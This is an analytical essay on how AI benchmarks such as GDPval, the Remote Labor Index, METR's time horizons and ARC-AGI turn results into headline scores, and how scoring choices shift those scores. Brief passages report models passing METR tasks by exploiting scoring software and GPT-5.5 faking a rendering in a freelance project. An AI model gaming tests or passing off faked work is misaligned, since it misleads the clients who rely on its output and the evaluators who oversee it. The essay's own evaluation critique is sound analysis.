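OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Thinking, the main version of GPT-5.2, its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". It based this claim on wins and ties combined. An appendix to the announcement also gives the share of clear wins, so readers can apply other rules. The two middle rows of the table are calculated from the other two.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
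|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Wins plus half of ties | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| Wins as a share of wins and losses | 36.7% | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| Wins plus ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |

With a cut-off of 50 percent, GPT-5 fails under every rule, and GPT-5.2 Pro, a slower and more expensive version, passes under every rule. The result depends on the rule only for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which falls 0.2 percentage points short when only wins count.

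But 50 percent is the right cut-off for only some of these rules. If a share t of comparisons end in a tie, a second professional exactly as good as the first would win (1 − t)/2 of all comparisons and win or tie (1 + t)/2. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, t is 0.211, so an equally good professional would score 39.5 percent on wins alone and 60.6 percent on wins plus ties. The model is about 10 points above both figures. OpenAI's claim therefore holds up on this test, although comparing 70.9 percent with 50 percent makes the lead look twice as large as it is. Counting each tie as half a win avoids this problem, because an equally good professional would always score 50 percent.

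The appendix also has a row labeled "no ties", with 61.0 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. This is probably the result when graders had to choose a winner. If so, they chose the model in slightly more than half of the comparisons they would otherwise have called ties, which supports counting a tie as half a win.

GPT-5 tied with the expert in only 3.3 percent of comparisons, so ties hardly affected its score. The headline score rose by 32 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 18 of those points came from additional ties with the expert. This is still a real improvement, because the share of comparisons lost to the expert fell from 61 to 29 percent.

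For some purposes a tie should count fully. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time saved when an expert tries a model first, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R the time to review its work (109 minutes on average), H the expert's own time (404 minutes) and w the share of deliverables that are good enough. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 Thinking is more than 11 times as fast as an expert, so M is under 37 minutes. An expert using the model finishes about 1.5 times as fast as without it if w is 70.9 percent, but only about 1.2 times as fast if w is 49.8 percent. The first estimate is better because it counts work that matches the expert's as good enough, and nobody needs to redo such work. Both estimates are far below OpenAI's figure of 11, which leaves out the time spent reviewing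 the model's work and redoing what isn't good enough.

### Forty-four occupations in one average

OpenAI's announcement says that GPT-5.2 "outperforms industry professionals at well-specified knowledge work tasks spanning 44 occupations". The score is an average over all 44, though a reader could easily take the claim to mean that the model wins in each one.

The breakdowns that Patwardhan and colleagues published at launch show how much the results behind such an average can vary. In some occupations several models were close to parity with the experts, while in others every model had a low win rate. The strongest models approached parity in the government, retail and wholesale trade sectors, but all models did badly in some other sectors. Even with a higher mean of 70.9 percent, as many as 25 of the 44 occupations could be just below 50 percent if the other 19 were close to 100.

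Requiring a model to pass in all 44 occupations would be too strict for GDPval, which has only five tasks per occupation. If a model's results vary by about 30 points from task to task, chance alone moves an occupation's score by about 13 points. A model whose true level was 60 percent in every occupation would then score below 50 percent in about ten of them by chance. GDPval has enough tasks to judge a model on all the occupations together, but it would need many more to judge it on the work of lawyers or nurses alone.

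The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to select the occupations but then gave them equal weight. General and operations managers in the United States earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion, yet each occupation has five tasks. Win rates also fell as tasks got longer, so weighting tasks by the hours they take would have lowered the scores at launch.

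### Whole projects and a client's verdict

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses larger units of work. It collects 240 projects, most of them past jobs bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each comes with a brief, input files and the deliverable the professional made. One project was to make five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, along with the 3D models. Another was to produce three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts and a set of technical plans for one apartment. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9.

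Trained evaluators, some of them subject experts, compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and choose one of three grades:

1. It does not satisfy the brief as well, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for grade 2 and is better overall.

Three evaluators judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The headline score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects graded 2 or 3. Grade 2 is in effect a tie, so this measure also counts ties along with wins.

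Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. Evaluators can reach high agreement by chance when almost every project fails, because two who each passed 3 percent of projects at random would agree 94 percent of the time. When the evaluators had to say which of two AI deliverables was better, or call a tie, agreement dropped to 56.9 percent.

The majority rule may have affected even the launch results. If 94.4 percent is the share of pairs of evaluators who gave the same verdict, about 8 percent of projects had a split vote. The six AI agents in those results completed fewer than 2 percent of projects on average. That average could have been as high as 10 percent if one favorable vote had been enough, and close to zero if all three had been required. The researchers also rechecked every success but only 50 of the failures. They found no mistakes in those 50,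 but the error rate among failures could still be as high as 5.8 percent, more than twice the best score at the time.

The agent Manus set that best score, 2.5 percent, in October 2025. Weighted by price instead of by number of projects, its score was 1.2 percent, because it completed work worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent.

Some of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent came from better test conditions, not better models. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. At launch, GPT-5 scored 1.7 percent with one harness and 0.8 percent with another, and an average attempt cost $2.34. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second AI agent that criticized the work until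 it approved the work or the budget ran out. These conditions are closer to how a company would use the models, so the later scores are probably more realistic.

An unfinished test also needs a rule for counting the missing projects. Fable 5's first score, 16.1 percent, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Counting the other 22 as failures would have lowered the score to 14.6 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* used the 16.1 percent figure, and its headline also fits the later figure of 15.8 percent.

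Replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge changes the result more. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on four older models matched the human pass rate of 3.3 percent. On newer models it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.3 percent, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

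### Where the gap comes from

The obvious explanation for the gap between 70.9 and 2.5 percent is granularity. A project with several parts fails if any part is bad, which is an "all" rule. If a model does each part acceptably with probability q, independently of the others, it completes a project of m parts with probability qᵐ.

Two models with scores on both measures provide a rough check. GPT-5 scored 38.8 percent on GDPval and 1.7 percent on the index, which is consistent with each project requiring success on a little over four parts, each as hard as a GDPval task. On that assumption, GPT-5.2 should have completed about 23 percent of the projects. It completed 2.5 percent, which would imply almost eleven parts per project. The projects had not changed, so granularity can't fully explain the gap between the two measures. The calculation is crude, and GPT-5's 1.7 percent represents only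 four projects, but even if its true rate were 4 percent, the prediction for GPT-5.2 would be far too high.

The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall as projects got longer, and may have risen slightly. This also suggests that size is not the main obstacle, since models should otherwise have done much better on the short projects.

The kind of work probably explains more. GDPval consists largely of office documents, while the index is heavy on video, 3D modeling, graphic design, audio and architecture, where models have to check their work by looking, listening or operating specialized software. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many such projects, which would therefore "not provide much information". If writing had made up a tenth of the index and Manus had completed 80 percent of the writing projects,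 its score would have been about 10 percent instead of 2.5.

A test meant to track progress has good reason to leave out writing, since a project that every model completes can't distinguish between them. The researchers also excluded only whole categories, never a single project because a model had solved it. Some of their other exclusions, such as tutoring and project management, probably removed work that AI would have failed. But with whole categories excluded, the low score can't support the paper's general conclusion that most economically valuable remote work is far beyond current AI. The researchers give their reason for dropping writing in an appendix, as OpenAI does with its figures for wins alone.

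GDPval favors the models in other ways too. It leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people, and it includes the whole context in the request. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, so that the model had to work out more for itself, GPT-5 did worse.

The effect of grading is harder to assess. As written, GDPval's rule is stricter, because a usable deliverable counts as a loss if the expert's is better. Patwardhan and colleagues had additional graders review the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. In about 29 percent of the ratings, graders judged the model's version "bad" or "catastrophic", in 23 percent they preferred it to the expert's, and in most of the rest they found it acceptable but weaker. On that basis, roughly 82 percent of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, compared with a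 headline score of 39 percent. Grading GDPval only on whether a client would accept the work would therefore have widened the gap between the two measures.

In practice, the index's evaluators may be harsher. They know which deliverable is the AI's, they are trained to spot typical AI mistakes, and they stop as soon as they find a critical flaw. Such bias could affect close calls, but there were few at launch. More than a third of the AI deliverables were incomplete, and 18 percent had corrupted files. In one typical failure, the AI delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

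The two designs also suit different questions. GDPval is a good way to find out whether AI can help a professional, because a model can be useful to a company without finishing whole projects, and small, fully specified tasks make blind comparison possible across very different occupations. The index is better for finding out whether a client could do without the professional, because someone who commissions a ring design has no use for a good rendering that comes with a faulty 3D model.

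Neither test measured how a second professional would do. This matters less for GDPval, where a professional of equal skill would score 50 percent if half of the ties count as wins. The index has no such reference point. Mazeika and colleagues excluded human failures by keeping only projects in which the freelancer's work was good enough for a client to accept. Another competent freelancer given the same briefs would surely score below 100 percent, though nobody knows by how much. Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, so it failed most of the projects, but it trails a typical freelancer by less than 84.2 points.

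Employers may apply yet another standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

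## How long a task AI can complete: METR's time horizon

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index report the share of tasks on which AI does well enough, and that share depends on how hard the chosen tasks are. METR, a research nonprofit, instead converts its results into a length of time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50 percent. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, GPT-5 about 2 hours 17 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, about 12 hours.

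The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work unsupervised. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's chart of horizons against release dates is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that it helped the campaign to slow AI development and presumably also convinced many people that investments in AI would pay off.

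### From attempts to a curve

The task set that METR used until late 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks each. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and software can score the answers. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR first assigns each task a human completion time. It hires professionals, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the arithmetic mean is 2.5. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that using arithmetic means would raise the averages by about 25 percent. METR excludes failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

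Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails. Some attempts pass by cheating, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring software. METR looks for these with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Suppose a model passes six of eight attempts at a task, but three of those passes are cheats. Its success rate is 75 percent if the cheats count as passes, 37.5 percent if they count as failures, and 60 percent if the reviewers discard them. Counting them as failures makes sense for someone who wants usable work, because cheating doesn't produce any.

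Similar tasks tend to give similar results, so METR reduces the influence of large families. Each task gets a weight of

w = 1 / √(number of tasks in its family)

A family of 16 tasks therefore has a total weight of 4, while a task in a family of its own has a weight of 1. The square root is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally, which would make the large family count 16 times as much as the single task, and weighting all families equally, which would make the two count the same.

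Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, taking the weights into account. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

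horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

### From twelve hours to nineteen seconds

For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes, and β is about 0.59. At a success rate of 80 percent, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/β, about 1.68, gives 0.097, and multiplying that by 719 minutes gives 70 minutes. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Required success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
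|---|---|
| 20% | about 124 hours |
| 50% | 11 h 59 min |
| 80% | about 1 h 10 min |
| 90% | about 18 min |
| 95% | about 5 min |
| 99% | about 19 seconds |

An enthusiast and a skeptic could quote the second and fifth rows about the same model, and both would be using METR's formula correctly. But the formula gives a horizon for any success rate, even one the data don't support. The 20 percent horizon is four times as long as the longest task. The curve still predicts success in 37 percent of attempts at that task's length, 30 hours, so none of the tasks is long enough for the model's predicted success rate to be close to zero.

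Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each approximate length. Passing all 300 would only just rule out a failure rate above 1 percent. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If faulty instructions made 2 percent of them impossible, no model could reach 99 percent at any length, so every 99 percent horizon would be zero. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, and the 19-second figure in the table isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 becomes unreliable after 19 seconds.

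A 50 percent horizon could mean that a model always solves half the tasks of that length or that it solves each of them half the time, and the truth is in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. An "any" rule, which counts a task as solved if at least one of six attempts passes, would give GPT-5 about 67 percent, and an "all" rule would give it about 33 percent. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, the "any" rule would give 98 percent. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's attempts at a task either all passed or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent.

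### The sensitivity study of March 2026

In March 2026 METR removed an extra term that had mistakenly made its fitted curves too flat. The correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Alexander Barry of METR then examined how much other choices affect the results, concentrating on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The table gives its horizons under several of these choices. The 80 percent figures in the first, third and fourth rows, and the 50 percent figure in the third, are calculated from his results.

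| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

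If the milestone is completing tasks as long as an eight-hour working day with 50 percent success, Opus 4.6 reaches it in the first three rows but not in the last three.

In the second row, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its results, but its 50 percent horizon fell by three hours. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and the fitting procedure heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the curve, so it crosses 50 percent at a longer task length and 80 percent at a shorter one. Removing those failures allows a steeper curve, which crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. A composite measure should not fall when a component improves, so this is a defect, although Barry found a large effect only for Opus 4.6.

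He also tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. To compare the methods, he left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the omitted results. Giving every model the same slope worked best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with their own tests, and using the same slope again beat METR's standard method on nearly all of them. That makes 8 hours 20 minutes a somewhat better estimate for Opus 4.6 than the 12 hours on METR's chart.

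The fourth row leaves out the 34 tasks whose instructions or solutions are public, in case a model has learned them in training. For most models this changes the 50 percent horizon by no more than 5 to 10 percent. For Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon by 40 percent, or nearly five hours, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a set of five long machine learning problems. On four of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had passed between 0 and 50 percent of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86 and 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems of this kind, and Barry thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

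The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of expert estimates come within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high on average, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. To gauge the effect, Barry added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, but the method is rough. Adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

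Some choices have little effect on the horizons. Removing the family weights or leaving out the shortest tasks changes them by less than 10 percent. Treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent.

Barry considers the selection of tasks more important than any of this. A different sample of similar tasks could often have halved or doubled a model's horizon. The range is wider for Opus 4.6, for which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra writes that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. All six figures in the table's middle column fall inside that interval, though the last only barely. The interval covers only the chance variation from sampling tasks of the kind METR already uses. Kwa estimates that horizons for operating a computer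 by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

### Few long tasks

In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 complained about the small number of tasks. The best models in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original set contained only 14 tasks of that length. The task descriptions were public, and many of the tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, which AI companies train their models on anyway. A company could therefore improve its models' horizons, perhaps unintentionally, by training on a few topics.

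A small group of tasks can strongly affect a model's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60 percent of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks between two and four hours long, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

METR has since enlarged the set, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals (METR, 2026). But it had measured human times for only five of the 31. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needs to add much longer tasks as models improve. In March, Cotra described the benchmark as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it.

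A more fundamental objection is that the hours add little to an ordinary percentage score. shash42 reproduced the exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy, without looking at which tasks it had solved. Another commenter pointed out that Opus 4.5 scored 75 percent on METR's tasks and GPT-5 scored 70 percent, but Opus 4.5 had about twice the time horizon. People can therefore play AI progress down or up by choosing which comparison to quote.

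The two figures are consistent because of how METR spaced the lengths of its tasks. The tasks range from one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly over those doublings, and a model solved every task up to its horizon and none beyond, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 percentage points to its accuracy. A METR employee made a similar argument in reply to shash42, saying that the exponential trend comes from spreading task lengths over a logarithmic scale and from scores rising at a steady rate, not from the logistic curve.

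That is a good defense of the calculation, but it depends on whether a doubling always represents the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using models' results to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method substantially changes the horizons of models with shorter horizons, such as those of the GPT-4 era, but makes almost no difference for the strongest models.

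### Does the trend survive?

METR gives more weight to the rate of growth than to any single horizon, and the evidence supports this. When ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

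A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, an error of that size moves a milestone's date by about five months. That is tolerable in a forecast that looks years ahead, but it can change whether a model counts as having passed an eight-hour horizon today.

METR also says that 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown in very similar ways, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, requiring a higher success rate delays a milestone but does not prevent it. The 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 is about ten times its 80 percent horizon, or 3.4 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the 80 percent horizon would reach 12 hours a little over a year after the 50 percent horizon did. At the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, the gap would be almost two years.

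METR reads the 50 and 80 percent horizons off the same curve, so the 80 percent horizon is not independent evidence. If every model's curve had the same slope, the ratio between the two horizons would be constant and they would necessarily grow at the same rate. METR lets the slope vary, but Kwa warns that because the curve has only two parameters, better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon.

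The 50 percent horizons of recent models have also grown faster than the 80 percent ones, as commenters noticed in a discussion of *METR Time Horizons*. One suggested that measurement error had inflated the 50 percent horizons. Barry's results fit that explanation, since a common slope reduces the ratio between the two horizons for Opus 4.6 from about ten to about five. METR's reply therefore works better for the long-run trend than for the newest models, which are usually the ones people want to assess.

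### Beyond sixteen hours

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An estimate of either 20 or 40 hours would have meant little more than that the horizon was too long to measure reliably.

METR published its next update on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The new set of tasks includes much longer ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every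 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

A working week is well above 16 hours, but the notice from May applied to the old tasks. The longer tasks make it possible to measure in this range, though not necessarily precisely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates. If these are no better than METR's earlier estimates, one in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship between difficulty and human time may change beyond 30 hours.

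The update also tested models on work that software cannot score. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Even a long time horizon on software tasks does not cover either kind of work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the horizons Naam derives from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of early September, he estimates 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. He extrapolated his long horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so they are not METR measurements.

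Naam is right that real work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR agrees. But using an 80 percent success rate makes the gap look larger. Suppose 15 percent of the requests inside a company fail for reasons unrelated to their length, perhaps because they are unclear or impossible. A model must then succeed on 94 percent of the rest to succeed on 80 percent of all requests. Based on the curve for Opus 4.6, these failures would reduce the 80 percent horizon from 70 minutes to 7 minutes, but the 50 percent horizon only from 12 hours to about 6.5 hours.

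## Whether AI matches humans on the ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests compare AI with untrained members of the public, whereas METR, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use people who do the work for a living. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, and their makers want them to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the first version in 2019, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the tests. The foundation wants to measure how far AI still is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

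The first two ARC-AGI tests show a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and how to win. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), at launch people could solve 100 percent of the games, and the best AI models scored below 1 percent. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the software around it.

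### What 100 percent means for people

The 100 percent is a group's score, not any one person's. For ARC-AGI-2, nine or ten people on average tried each task, and the foundation required at least two of them, who could be different people for each task, to solve it within two attempts. If ten people each solved only a fifth of the tasks, but every task had two solvers, the group would score 100 percent although each member scored 20 percent. The foundation also left out tasks that fewer than two people solved, so the group's score had to be 100 percent.

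The average participant did much worse. The foundation scores commercial AI models on 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks that it does not publish. Its chart of the human results suggests that an average of about 4.8 people solved each of these tasks, so the average participant solved about half. The foundation has also given an average of 75 percent, but that figure covers the whole collection and is probably higher because the collection includes many easier training tasks.

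For ARC-AGI-1, the human entry on the leaderboard was 98 percent, the actual score of one person who tried all 100 private tasks. ARC-AGI-2 is harder, but its human entry is 100 percent, so a reader comparing the two would conclude that people find it slightly easier. The two kinds of baseline can be far apart. In a separate study of ARC-AGI-1, crowd workers averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation tasks, but 99 percent of the tasks had at least one solver among about ten workers.

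On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent in late 2025, about the same as the average participant. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 95.8 percent for GPT-6.2 and 93.8 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. So AI matched the average participant about a year ago but still hasn't matched the participants as a group.

ARC-AGI-3 uses the same rule. About ten people tried each game once, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the attempts and successes for the 25 public games, which total 145 successes in 342 first attempts, or 42 percent. The table, calculated from the same list, shows how many of these games people "can solve" under different counting rules.

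| Players who must finish the game | Games that qualify |
|---|---|
| At least two | 25 of 25 |
| At least three | 23 of 25 |
| At least half | 10 of 25 |
| More than half | 6 of 25 |
| All | 1 of 25 |

Some very hard games can meet the two-solver requirement. If only one person in five can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it is still 62 percent. The requirement also gets easier to meet as more people try the game. One public game, bp35, had only two successes in 14 attempts.

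The 42 percent probably understates what people can do. Testers had about 20 minutes per game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Testers earned $5 for each game they finished within a 90-minute session, so they could earn more by giving up on a hard game and trying another. One game, lp85, also accounted for 54 of the 342 attempts and had a low success rate. Giving every game equal weight raises the average to 45 percent.

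The two-solver rule works as a check that a puzzle is fair, because it establishes that ordinary people can solve each game without training, as ARC Prize claims. But it is a poor baseline for a single AI model, because it compares one player with the combined successes of a group. A fairer comparison would give ten models a try at each game and count the game as solved if any two succeeded.

### From actions to a score

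Finishing a game isn't enough for full marks on ARC-AGI-3. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs, compared with a human baseline. An action is a move or click that affects the game, and thinking doesn't count. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each completed level, divide the human baseline by the number of actions the AI took, and square the result. A level score can't exceed 1.15, and an unfinished level scores zero.
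2. Multiply each level score by the number of the level, add up the results, and divide by the sum of all the level numbers. A game score can't exceed what the AI would get for exactly matching the baseline on every level it completed.
3. Take the average over all games.

Suppose an AI plays a game with six levels and gets stuck on the last one.

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Score × level number |
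|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.15 (4.00 without the cap) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 36 | 40 | 0.81 | 4.05 |
| 6 | 50 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 10.51 and the level numbers to 21, so the game score is 50 percent. The limit in the second step, 15/21 or 71 percent, makes no difference here. With the same play, the AI would score 59 percent if the ratios weren't squared, and 64 percent if they were squared but all levels counted equally. It completed 83 percent of the levels, but failed the game by the standard the human testers had to meet.

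The printed formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32. The paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give a maximum of 1.15. In the example, the difference is less than one percentage point.

The foundation has good reasons for each of these choices. Squaring penalizes an AI that tries moves at random until something works. Without it, an AI that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. Later levels count more because the first is a tutorial that even random play sometimes completes. The cap prevents one lucky shortcut from raising the score for a whole game.

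Together, though, these choices make any score below 100 percent hard to interpret. A model would get 62.7 percent if it matched the baseline in about 63 percent of the games and scored zero in the rest, or if it finished every game but always needed 26 percent more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that real models are closer to the first case, because once they understand a game they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

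Counting only actions is another choice. *ARC-AGI-3* lists time, computing and risk as other resources that a player uses up, and calls the decision to reduce them all to actions "opinionated". GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. If the score measured money instead of actions, people would still be far ahead. (ARC Prize has a testing policy that limits a run to $10,000, but all twelve runs it published for Astra cost more than that.)

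### A new baseline in April 2026

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that when ARC-AGI-3 launched, the human baseline was the second-best of ten players and a level score could not exceed 100 percent. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation changed the baseline to the median player on each level and raised the cap to 115 percent. If the number of players is even, it uses the slower of the middle two.

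ARC Prize gives two reasons for the higher cap. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the second-best player's count. And someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100 percent, because good levels couldn't make up for the bad one. The higher cap makes the rule slightly compensatory within a game.

According to the foundation, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The small effect for AI is unsurprising, because the models completed hardly any levels in April and the baseline only affects scores on completed levels. The choice of baseline can matter a great deal for a stronger model. If the second-best player finishes a level in 20 actions, and the median player and an AI each take 30, the AI scores 44 percent under the old rule and 100 percent under the new one. The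 small effect for people is harder to understand, since on most levels many more players match the median than match the second-best.

The new cap also lets an AI score 100 percent without matching the median player on every level, although ARC Prize writes that a 100 percent score means the AI has matched or beaten the median on every level of every game. Under the old cap, a 100 percent score did mean matching or beating the baseline on every level, but the baseline was the second-best player. Now a model that uses at least 7 percent fewer actions than the baseline on a level gets 1.15 for it, which can make up for a lower score on another level. In a six-level game, a model that earned 1.15 on each of the first five levels could use 26 percent more actions than the median player on the last and most important level and still score 100 percent.

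The foundation calculates the median for each level using only the players who completed that level. Only two of the 12 people who tried the public game sp80 finished it, so the baseline for its last level is the slower of those two. A median of all 12 could not be calculated, because most of them never got that far. METR makes a similar choice when it averages only successful human attempts. On hard levels, the baseline therefore represents a fairly good player, and a model that matches it has done better than most of the people who tried.

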